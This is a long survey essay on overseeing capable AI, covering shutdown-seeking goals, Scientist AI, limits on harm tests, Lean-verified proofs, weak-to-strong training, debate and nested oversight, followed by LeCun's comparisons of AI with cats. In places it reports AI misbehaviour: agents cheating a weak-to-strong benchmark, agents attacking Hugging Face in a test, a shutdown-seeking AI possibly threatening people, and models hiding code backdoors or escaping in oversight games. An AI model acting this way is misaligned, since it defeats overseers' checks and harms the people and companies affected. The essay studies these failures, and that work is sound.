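John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that gaps in an agent's preferences make it miss gains, so a capable agent would have a reason to fill them. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid such losses without filling the gaps, by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest the opposite approach, which is to give an AI shutdown as its only final goal and let it reach that goal by doing useful work. If it escaped control, it would probably just switch itself off, though it might also threaten people to make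 them shut it down.

These proposals describe what an agent should prefer, but developers would have to train those preferences into it. Training can produce a different goal from the one developers meant, as it did with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Agents in grid worlds are also far simpler than an agent that can read about its own shutdown button.

### Bengio's system without goals

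Bengio would rather avoid the problem by building a system with no goals to protect, which he and his colleagues called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would propose theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A doctor could ask how likely a new drug is to damage the liver. After answering, the system would have no unfinished task and so no reason to resist being switched off.

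Scientist AI could also guard ordinary agents by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. The limit would have to be very strict. If it were one in a thousand, agents taking a million actions a day could cause as many as 1,000 harmful events daily. A limit of one in a billion would be much safer, but Scientist AI would then need accurate probabilities for events that may never have happened. LeCun's guardrails have the same weakness because they also depend on good predictions.

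A prediction can also change the outcome. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Training that rewarded accuracy could then favour predictions that come true because people believe them. Developers could reduce this risk by having the system predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

A system without goals is also easy to turn into one that pursues them. Somebody could ask it which action is most likely to make a company rich, have a short program carry out the answer, and repeat. Companies have a strong reason to do this, because customers pay for agents that finish a job. Bengio raised a similar worry in the 2019 exchange with LeCun and Russell, writing that even if researchers find ways to make AI safe, nobody can rule out that someone will release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed.

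## Can people check the work of a system more capable than they are?

An AI that accepts correction is of little use to people who can't tell when it needs correcting. In the off-switch game, an overseer who makes too many mistakes loses her influence even over a machine whose goal is to help her. Most plans for controlling very capable systems therefore need people, or weaker AIs they trust, to judge the systems' work.

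### Does computer science rule it out?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that nobody can build a perfect test for whether a program will harm people. The argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of working out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts, making the prediction wrong.

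A perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem, as follows:

1. Suppose the test exists. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly determines whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T that has no connection to the outside world, so that running it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program that runs T and then, if T ever stops, opens the floodgates of a dam above a town.
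4. The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise it doesn't.
5. Running the harm test on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. No test can do that for every T, so the harm test can't exist.

For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. The floodgates then open only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false, so the harm test would have to determine whether it is true.

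The proof is valid, but it has little to do with superintelligence, since the floodgate program has only two steps. Offices still use spreadsheet macros even though the same reasoning rules out a perfect test for whether a macro will ever delete a file.

Under the theorem, no single test can be right about every possible program. Developers only need to be right about the program they plan to run, and they can choose one that is easy to check. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. The core has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof has about 200,000.

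A test can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes answering "not proved safe". Linux, the operating system on most internet servers, has a test like this for small programs that users want to load into its core. The test admits only programs it can prove will stop and stay within their own memory. It rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think this doesn't help with a superintelligence, which would need an unrestricted programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But seL4, which engineers have verified, is written in C, an unrestricted language. The input is a more serious problem, because a proof that a program never harms anyone would need a precise definition of harm and an accurate model of the world. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed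 for the sake of argument that somebody could write perfect safety rules, but in practice nobody can.

They also pointed out how hard it is to analyse even tiny programs. When they wrote, researchers believed that about 40 very simple programs, each with only five internal states, would run forever, but couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online group of volunteers settled all the five-state cases and checked their proof by computer. People can often settle particular cases, even though no method will work for programs of every size.

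### Yampolskiy's burden of proof

Yampolskiy goes further than Alfonseca and colleagues, claiming that nobody can fully control a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He chose the hardest case because anyone who could control such a system could also control simpler ones. He also wants to shift the burden of proof. Computer scientists usually make sure a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, he writes, and nobody has shown that the control problem is solvable.

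Yudkowsky says "impossible" can mean either that somebody has proved from stated axioms that a thing can't be done, or only that the speaker can't see how to do it. Yampolskiy says he is trying to show the first, mathematical kind of impossibility. But theorems like the one about harm tests concern all programs at once, and developers can choose which program to build. The lack of a proof that control is possible is also weak evidence that it's impossible, since engineers rarely have such a proof for anything, and nobody had one for jet travel.

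Much of the disagreement is about the word "fully". Yampolskiy accepts that people can completely verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and that some control of more capable systems may be possible in some situations. But he thinks anything short of 100% safety is inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake. Regulators of other dangerous technologies accept small risks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States requires the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 per year.

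Yampolskiy can reply that a reactor accident doesn't end human history, and that small risks add up. If each new generation of AI has a probability $p$ of escaping control permanently, people keep control through $n$ generations with probability $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 1\%$, that probability falls to one half after 69 generations, and at 0.1% after about 690. People would need $p$ to be very low, though not zero, and to stay low as the systems improve.

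### Checking can be easier than finding

Someone looking for the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 can try dividing it by each prime in order, which takes 22 divisions before reaching 83. Someone who is given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. The difference becomes enormous with longer numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody can work back from the product to the primes, and much of the internet's security has depended on this.

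A child with a calculator could therefore check a superintelligence's factoring without having to trust the superintelligence or understand its method.

Some answers are harder to check. To be sure that a chess program's recommended move is the best one, a player has to examine the alternatives, which is most of the work of finding the move. Someone can prove that a program has a security hole by breaking in, but no single demonstration can prove that it has none. Overseers of AI often need to confirm that something is absent, such as when they check that an agent did nothing harmful in a million steps.

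### A proof that nobody understood

When Alpöge announced his and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, he released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files instead of an ordinary paper, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He also drafted an English prose version with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two days after the announcement, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

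By then mathematicians had already certified the proof. The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs in which every step has to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps one at a time. If a proof has established A and that A implies B, the kernel accepts B. It doesn't need any information about why B matters or how anyone thought of it.

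Lean's kernel has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have therefore written several kernels independently and in different languages, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. One of them, nanoda, accepted the Riemann proof after about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, after about three. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own check at the University of Waterloo found that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda went through the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind them without an error.

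Lean files are computer programs, so they could also contain code that attacks the machine that checks them. According to Mint, the volunteers guarded against this by extracting the proof into a form that can't run as a program and checking that version.

People still had to read the statement of the theorem themselves, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. Fortunately, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already added a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Alpöge and Claude proved that statement, so the reviewers could read a short definition that other people had written more than a year earlier and have the kernels check the 17 million lines.

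Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/230 the length of the original. Six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help draft a 265-page guide for human readers, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

The gap argument does not straightforwardly apply here. A kernel has essentially no intelligence, and Claude is far better at mathematics than most of the people who ran the check. Yet Claude could not have persuaded a correct kernel to accept an invalid step, because a kernel doesn't respond to persuasion. It would help people a great deal if they could use this kind of check on everything a superintelligence did.

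### What if nobody can state the task exactly?

The Riemann check was possible because there was an exact statement of what Claude had to prove and a formal language in which a computer could check each step. Suppose a hospital asks a model to reorganise its emergency department so that fewer patients die. Nobody can write a theorem that holds if and only if the plan is good. The hospital could try the plan for a year and count the deaths, but a bad plan would have killed people by then, and the count would also depend on how severe the winter was.

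Even in mathematics, formal checking can take a lot of work. One measure of this is the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that the factor is probably very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why people have formalised so little of the field. AI is reducing this obstacle, since models can now write most of the formal code. In August 2026 Anthropic had a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem of about 13 million lines, most of them written by a machine.

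Software falls between mathematics and hospital management in how easily people can check it. Lean grew out of a tool for finding bugs in programs, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). If a company can state exactly what a program must never do, such as send data outside its own network, an AI could write the program along with a proof that it never does so, and a kernel could check the proof. Companies could use this to confine an agent much more securely, but it would not show whether the agent's advice was honest.

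An exact check can also miss part of what people want. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's marking program could verify the hidden codes perfectly. But OpenAI also wanted the agents to get the codes by the intended route and to leave other companies alone, and a correct code did not show whether the agents had done either.

In a post that appears in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky predicts that the methods behind the proof will "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the development of better AI. If he is right, people may end up with systems that are superhuman at mathematics and hacking, while still judging their honesty and good sense by reading what the systems write.

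### Can a weak teacher train a strong student?

Researchers can't yet experiment on systems that are superhuman at everything, so they use a stand-in, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the best-known version in 2023 and called it weak-to-strong generalisation. It has four steps:

1. Train a weak model on questions with correct answers, and measure its accuracy on new questions.
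2. Have the weak model answer a further set of questions, mistakes included.
3. Train a strong model on the weak model's answers, and measure its accuracy.
4. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak teacher} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

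If the weak teacher scores 60%, the strong student 72% and the student trained on correct answers 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong student scores no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it scores as well as the student trained on correct answers.

A strong student model can outdo a weaker teacher, even with only the teacher's answers to learn the task from, because it has already learned a great deal from reading. When it sees a few hundred film reviews that its teacher has marked as positive or negative, mostly correctly, the easiest pattern to pick up is the real difference between praise and criticism. The teacher's mistakes follow no such simple pattern, so the student tends not to reproduce them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 follow-up, describes the usual assumption that the weak supervisor only has to draw out what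 the strong model already knows.

Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4, when trained on answers from a teacher about as capable as the much older GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they also rewarded it for staying confident in its own answers where it disagreed with the teacher. Ordinary training on the teacher's answers recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which of two replies people prefer, which is closer to how companies train chatbots.

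The method works badly when the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern. If human raters regularly prefer flattering answers, a strong student can learn that preference as easily as the truth, which is roughly what happened to GPT-4o. The experiments also don't test a student that deliberately gives wrong answers that the teacher will accept.

The size of the gap between teacher and student also matters. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights improved more under a teacher of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion. So with the same teacher, the method should become less useful as the student becomes more capable.

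AI systems may find better methods than people have. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The task was again to predict which chat replies people prefer, with a weak teacher of half a billion weights and a strong student of 4 billion. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

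That is close to a complete solution of the test problem, but the methods did not transfer well to other settings. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

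The agents also cheated. On the mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher. On the programming questions, an agent worked out which model had probably written each solution and used that to guess whether the solution was right. The researchers could recognise these tricks because they knew what the experiment was for, and they could measure progress because they had the correct answers. People who supervise a superintelligence on questions that only it can answer will not have the correct answers to check against.

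*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a larger study from August 2026, had AI systems acting as researchers work on ten known faults in models' behaviour. Anthropic gives deception and flattery as examples of the faults that such benchmarks measure. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety attempted the same kind of work. According to the paper, the study covers only faults that existing tests can measure, so the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and the improvements may not last if developers train the models further on other tasks. An AI company could use such systems to fix flattery quickly, but it would still need people to notice the next fault and devise a test for it.

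### Two models argue before a judge

Overseers can also get help with judging. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge picks the winner, which training would then reward. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, making honest argument the best strategy.

Suppose one model gives $5 million as the total of a company's 1,024 payments, and its opponent disputes that total. The judge has time to check only one payment. She asks the first model for the totals of the first 512 payments and the last 512. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. They split that half in the same way, and after ten rounds only a single payment is in dispute, which the judge looks up to settle the disagreement.

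Irving and colleagues tried a simple version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole picture argued for different digits and chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

Early results with language were disappointing. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading short arguments for both sides did not help people answer hard questions about a text they had too little time to read. Longer debates worked better. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues reported that judges who could not read the text reached 84% accuracy after a debate between two people who had read it, compared with 74% when they had only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

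In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker model judges from 48% to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. The judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging, because one might expect persuasive models to be better at misleading people.

In these reading experiments the debaters could quote the text, and the experimenters' software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judge could check part of the evidence exactly. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in 2024. Debate worked better than a single adviser on all of them. But it clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On other tasks, including mathematics and logic, the results were mixed. These mixed results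 are more relevant to superintelligence, because it would differ from its overseers mainly in being able to reason in ways they couldn't follow, rather than in having read a particular document.

Debate also has a known theoretical weakness. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could make a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find. If only one of the argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, an opponent who can't locate it can only pick a step at random, and the judge will find that step sound 999 times out of 1,000. The payments example avoids this because the opponent can recalculate every total.

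According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved guarantees in 2024 for a form of debate in which honesty does not require far more computing than the task. In 2025 they worked out conditions under which debate stays reliable despite hidden mistakes. Nobody knows how often real questions about medicine, business or AI safety meet those conditions.

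### How fast does oversight get worse as the gap grows?

Engels and colleagues, four researchers at MIT, tried to measure this directly. They had 14 language models play four games in which one model tries to misbehave and another tries to stop it. They took each model's rating for general ability from a public website where people compare chatbots, and separately rated its skill as an attacker and as an overseer in each game. The ratings work as in chess, so a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about 91%.

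They then fitted lines to the ratings and estimated how often oversight would succeed when the attacker is 400 points more capable than the overseer:

| Game | What the attacker does | What the overseer does | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong | Judges which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hides among five other players and eliminates them | Finds the hidden player by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
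| Backdoor Code | Hides a harmful flaw in a working program | Detects the flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Tries to prevent the escape | 9.4% |

At this gap, oversight almost always fails in three of the games and is nearly worthless in the fourth, debate. The figure for debate is much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

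The decimal places overstate how precise these estimates are. The most capable model in the study was 274 points above the least capable, so the 400-point figures come from extending the fitted lines beyond the observed range. The models were also role-playing, and a third model, which decided who won the Wargames, kept introducing the same fictional scientist for the AI to manipulate. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable on both sides.

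How the ratings changed with general ability may be more informative than the estimates. In debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but barely better attackers. In Mafia, detection and deception both improved, but detection improved faster. Attackers gained more from ability than overseers did only in Backdoor Code, where more capable attackers wrote more flaws that worked but were no better at hiding them. So a gap in ability favours the attacker, but progress that makes both sides more capable may favour the overseer in some tasks.

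That gives people a reason to use a model they trust to check a slightly more capable one, then use that one to check the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose that an overseer beats an equally capable attacker 99% of the time, and that both skills rise in step with general ability. If people try to oversee a system 1,000 points above the model they trust in one stage, the formula gives a 24% chance of success. If they use six equal stages, each stage has a 97.4% chance of success, and the chance that all six succeed is 86%. But if overseers beat equally capable attackers only half the time, adding stages doesn't help, and even the best plan has about a 0.3% chance of success. Success therefore depends heavily on finding forms of oversight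 that strongly favour the overseer, as formal proof does.

Even in the favourable case, a 14% chance of failure is very high if failure is permanent. The calculation also assumes that a model that passes one check can be trusted to carry out the next. If a model deceives its overseer at the third stage, people will unknowingly rely on a deceptive model at the fourth, and it may help its successor pass the check there.

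Overseers also have to do the checks they are capable of doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, because a company may skip checks that are too expensive or slow. AI that does AI research could widen the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves by producing more work than staff can review, or narrow it by doing some of the reviewing. In July, OpenAI had monitors but wasn't running them on the test that went wrong.

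## Is a language model less intelligent than a cat?

If today's systems are less intelligent than a cat, people have plenty of time to learn how to oversee systems more capable than themselves. LeCun has compared AI with animals for years. In 2017, when he directed AI research at Facebook, he said that machines were superhuman in some areas but "not even close to a rat" in general intelligence (quoted in SwissCognitive, 2017).

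By February 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, LeCun had switched from comparing AI with a rat to comparing it with a cat. He posted that researchers would have to reach cat-level and dog-level AI before human-level AI, and that a house cat has far more common sense than any language model. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces the post. In May 2024, in the post that compared AI with the aircraft of 1925, he wrote that working out how to control systems smarter than people would not be urgent until researchers had at least "the beginning of a hint" of how to build one that outdoes a cat.

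The comparison became famous that October, when Christopher Mims interviewed LeCun for the Wall Street Journal. The headline, which Simple Model's *AI Boom's Best-Credentialed Skeptic* gives, was "This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat". In the passages that Slashdot quotes, LeCun credits cats with four abilities that he says the most advanced models lack:

1. a mental model of the physical world
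2. persistent memory
3. some ability to reason
4. a capacity for planning

The investor Mark Cuban made a similar comparison when he told Fortune (2024) that his dog could find its way in any new situation, whereas an AI shown a video would not "have a clue", probably for at least another decade. At the time, Google's Gemini 1.5 could already answer questions about an hour of video.

### From language models to robots

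LeCun's claim has varied in strength. At a World Economic Forum debate in January 2025, he listed the four abilities as things that current systems "really don't do very well", and moments later said that language models were "not capable of any of this". The weaker claim is easy to defend, since a system can plan and still plan badly, but one good plan is enough to refute the stronger claim.

In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that a "pure" language model only produces one token after another, without searching for an answer. He accepted that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He said these are no longer pure language models and called their method a very primitive form of search. That may be a fair description of how they work, but people who ask whether AI can plan usually mean the products that companies sell, which use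 such methods.

By November 2026 he was writing mainly about machines that move. In his reply to Musk after the Riemann proof, he discussed cars and robots and mentioned cats only in passing. In 2023 he had claimed that language models lacked common sense. A robot may fail to clear a table because its software has no common sense or because its fingers can't feel the plates.

### Has a four-year-old seen more than a language model?

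LeCun attributes the gap between models and animals largely to what they learn from, and he supports this with a calculation about a four-year-old child. As the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức sets it out, a typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and its eyes send its brain about 2 megabytes a second:

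$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\ \text{MB} \approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

The child has therefore taken in about twice as many bytes as the model. An earlier version of the calculation, which Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, wrote down, put the child much further ahead:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
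| Total for the model | 20 TB | 60 TB |
| Bytes per second from each nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Total for the child | 1,150 TB | 115 TB |
| Child's lead | more than 50 times | about 2 times |

Most of the difference comes from the assumption about nerve fibres, about a million of which run from each eye to the brain. Measurements support the later version. Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas in 2006 and used them to estimate that a human retina sends about 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) a second.

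The calculation is good evidence for the modest claim that a child gets a large amount of information about the world that a model trained only on text never gets. Finding more text can't make up for this, because models already train on much of what exists. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* puts all the text on the internet at about 100 terabytes, which a person would need 400,000 years to read.

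Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. At a constant 2 megabytes a second, a child who stares at a white wall for ten minutes takes in 1.2 gigabytes, as much as the text of about 2,000 novels. LeCun knows that video is repetitive and thinks this helps, because a system can learn from the repetition that objects keep their shape and don't vanish. If he is right, as he may well be, the kind of data a child gets matters much more than the amount.

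Children born blind also grow up with ordinary common sense. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun answers that these children get their data through touch, which is again a point about the kind of data.

The same sum for a cat starts with about 190,000 fibres in each optic nerve. If each fibre carries 1 byte a second and a kitten is awake for ten hours a day, it has taken in about 2.5 terabytes by the age of six months. That is about 4% of what the language model gets, and by then the kitten can climb curtains and catch flies. So a cat's common sense must come from the kind of data it sees, a better way of learning, or what evolution built in before birth, rather than from seeing more data than a language model.

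Children also learn language after hearing very little of it. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day would have heard about 105 million words by the age of four, and calls this estimate ludicrously high. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, roughly 140,000 times as many. This comparison is better support than the one with the child's eyes for LeCun's view that something is missing from the way models learn, because it counts words on both sides.

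His premise about text is also out of date. Citi Newsroom reported that he said at a conference in Paris that these systems don't understand the underlying reality of the world because they are "purely trained on text". Most leading models are now also trained on images, and several on sound and video.

### How big is a cat's brain?

In February 2024 LeCun also compared sizes, saying that a cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion in total. GPT-4 was then rumoured to have about 1.76 trillion weights. He argued that if the largest models were already the size of a cat's brain and still not as smart as a cat, they must lack something conceptually big.

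Débora Jardim-Messeder, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published neuron counts for eight carnivore species in 2017. They dissolved the brains of one or two animals of each species and counted the neurons' nuclei in the resulting liquid. The cat had about 250 million neurons in its cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and learning, and roughly 1.2 billion in its whole brain. Dogs had about twice as many neurons in the cortex as cats.

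Estimates of the number of connections per neuron vary more. A cat's brain has 2.4 trillion connections if each neuron has 2,000, and almost 10 trillion if each has 8,000, the number IBM researchers assumed in their 2009 simulation of a cat-scale cortex.

The linguist Mark Liberman pointed out on Language Log that a connection between two living cells is also much more complicated than a single weight. His readers argued for the other side that a cat uses most of its brain to see, hear, balance and move. A language model also doesn't have to regulate a heartbeat. These corrections have opposite effects on the comparison and nobody knows how large they are, so we can infer very little from the size of a cat's brain about whether a model should be as smart as a cat.

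### What do cats do in experiments?

In the 1890s, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and put fish outside. A cat could open the door by pulling a loop, pressing a lever or stepping on a platform, depending on the box. At first the cats clawed and bit at everything until they made the right movement by accident. One cat took 160 seconds to get out the first time, 30 the second and 90 the third. By the 24th attempt it took 7 seconds.

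Thorndike (1898) argued that a cat that understood the mechanism would have suddenly started escaping quickly and continued to do so. The escape times fell gradually and unevenly, so he concluded that success had simply strengthened the movements that came before it. Reinforcement learning in AI works on much the same principle. In one box, Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked itself. The cats learned this too, and their licks gradually shrank to a slight movement.

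The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler later objected that Thorndike's cats often had no chance to understand, because they couldn't see how the loop was connected to the door. In 2009, Emma Whitt and colleagues avoided this problem by placing a string in full view under a clear plastic cover, with a treat tied to the far end. All 15 cats learned to pull the treat out. When the researchers laid two strings side by side and tied a treat to only one, no cat consistently chose the right string. When the strings crossed, one cat consistently chose the wrong string and the others did no better than chance. The cats had learned that pulling strings brings food, but apparently not that the food has to be attached.

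Cats do better with hidden things. The standard tests come from Piaget, who invented them for babies. A cat that sees a toy disappear behind one of several screens will look behind the right one. In a harder test, the experimenter hides the toy in a cup, moves the cup behind a screen, secretly leaves the toy there and shows the cat the empty cup. François Doré found in 1986 that cats failed this test, which most children pass by the age of two. In 1992, Claude Dumas designed a version closer to hunting, in which the target moved while the cat walked round a barrier, and cats did better.

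In 2016 Saho Takagi and colleagues in Kyoto tested whether cats expect a noise to have a cause. An experimenter shook a container in front of each of 30 cats. Iron balls inside either rattled or were held silent by an electromagnet. The experimenter then turned the container over, and a ball either fell out or didn't. The cats looked longer when a rattling container dropped nothing or a silent one dropped a ball. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. This suggests that cats use sound to predict an object they can't see, which would help them hunt mice in the dark.

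So cats predict some events well but are bad at working out why their own actions succeed. A current language model can easily explain which of two crossed strings leads to the treat, but it would need a robot to pull one.

### Can AI systems tell what is physically possible?

Researchers have put language models through similar tests. Animal-AI is a simulated arena with walls, ramps and boxes, built to copy laboratory experiments on animals. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues at Cambridge let three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, control a figure in the arena. The models received pictures of what lay ahead and wrote simple commands to move and turn. They could complete some of the tasks without special training, but children did better on the same tasks, especially when the food was out of sight or hard to reach. These models are more than two years old, so their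 scores are weak evidence about current ones.

In another kind of test, the system has to pick which of two videos shows something impossible. In one video a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side, and in the other it never reappears. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues reported in 2025 that V-JEPA, a system based on LeCun's ideas, was right 98% of the time on an existing test of this kind, while language models that could process video scored close to chance.

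V-JEPA learns from video by predicting a simplified description of what comes next instead of every pixel. When a tree sways in the wind, nobody can predict where each leaf will be a second later, and a system that tries will produce a blur. V-JEPA can ignore the leaves and predict that the tree will still be there.

Results on a harder test are less favourable to LeCun. Later in 2025 a group at Meta released IntPhys 2, which has more complex and realistic scenes. Most of the systems it tested scored close to 50%, whereas people were right nearly every time. Meta said at the same time that even V-JEPA 2, its improved system, fell clearly short of people on its new physics tests. V-JEPA 2 had learned from more than a million hours of video, about sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. More video of this kind evidently isn't enough to produce a child's understanding of objects.

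After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, V-JEPA 2 could control a mechanical arm in laboratories that were not in its training data. Given a picture of the desired result, it planned the arm's movements much as LeCun's objective-driven design would. It picked up an unfamiliar object and put it in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts, which is less reliable than a healthy cat reaching its food bowl. It took about 16 seconds to plan each movement.

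### Robots and driverless cars

In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot. When the journalist Joanna Stern tried it, Neo took five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher, even though a person was steering it: a 1X employee wearing a headset in another room. Robots therefore fall short of an eight-year-old at least partly because of their hands, motors and sense of touch.

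Software is improving as well. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in, although they didn't always succeed. Their software started as a language model that could also process images, and the company trained it further to produce movements. Still, LeCun's claim that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old is hard to dispute. None of the three replies to his post that NDTV quotes names a robot that does.

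One of those replies objects to LeCun's remark about cars, saying that superhuman driverless cars already carry customers. LeCun had asked for level 5, the highest on the car industry's scale, which means a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, in all conditions. Waymo's taxis are at level 4, since they drive with nobody at the wheel but only in areas and conditions the company has approved. By September 2025 they had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The company has an interest in reporting a favorable figure, but it publishes the data behind it.

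LeCun's figure of twenty hours is about how fast people learn. He made the argument years ago, when he told Gènéthique that a car would need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice and would cause thousands of accidents in the process. Teenagers do learn much faster than that, but they also drive worse than the taxis. Per mile, American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes as older drivers. The example also has little to do with cats, since they can't learn to drive.

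### Moravec's paradox

People have long been puzzled that machines can prove theorems but can't clear a table. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing, moving and grabbing things for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them very good at it. People have done mathematics for only a few thousand years and are bad at it. We judge a task by how much effort it takes us, so walking across a cluttered room seems trivial and long division seems clever, although walking across the room needs far more computation. LeCun agrees, and told Manyika that human intelligence is so specialised that a $30 gadget can beat us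 at chess. He added that science fiction writers once tested robots by having them solve integrals, a task that turned out to be hard for people but not for computers.

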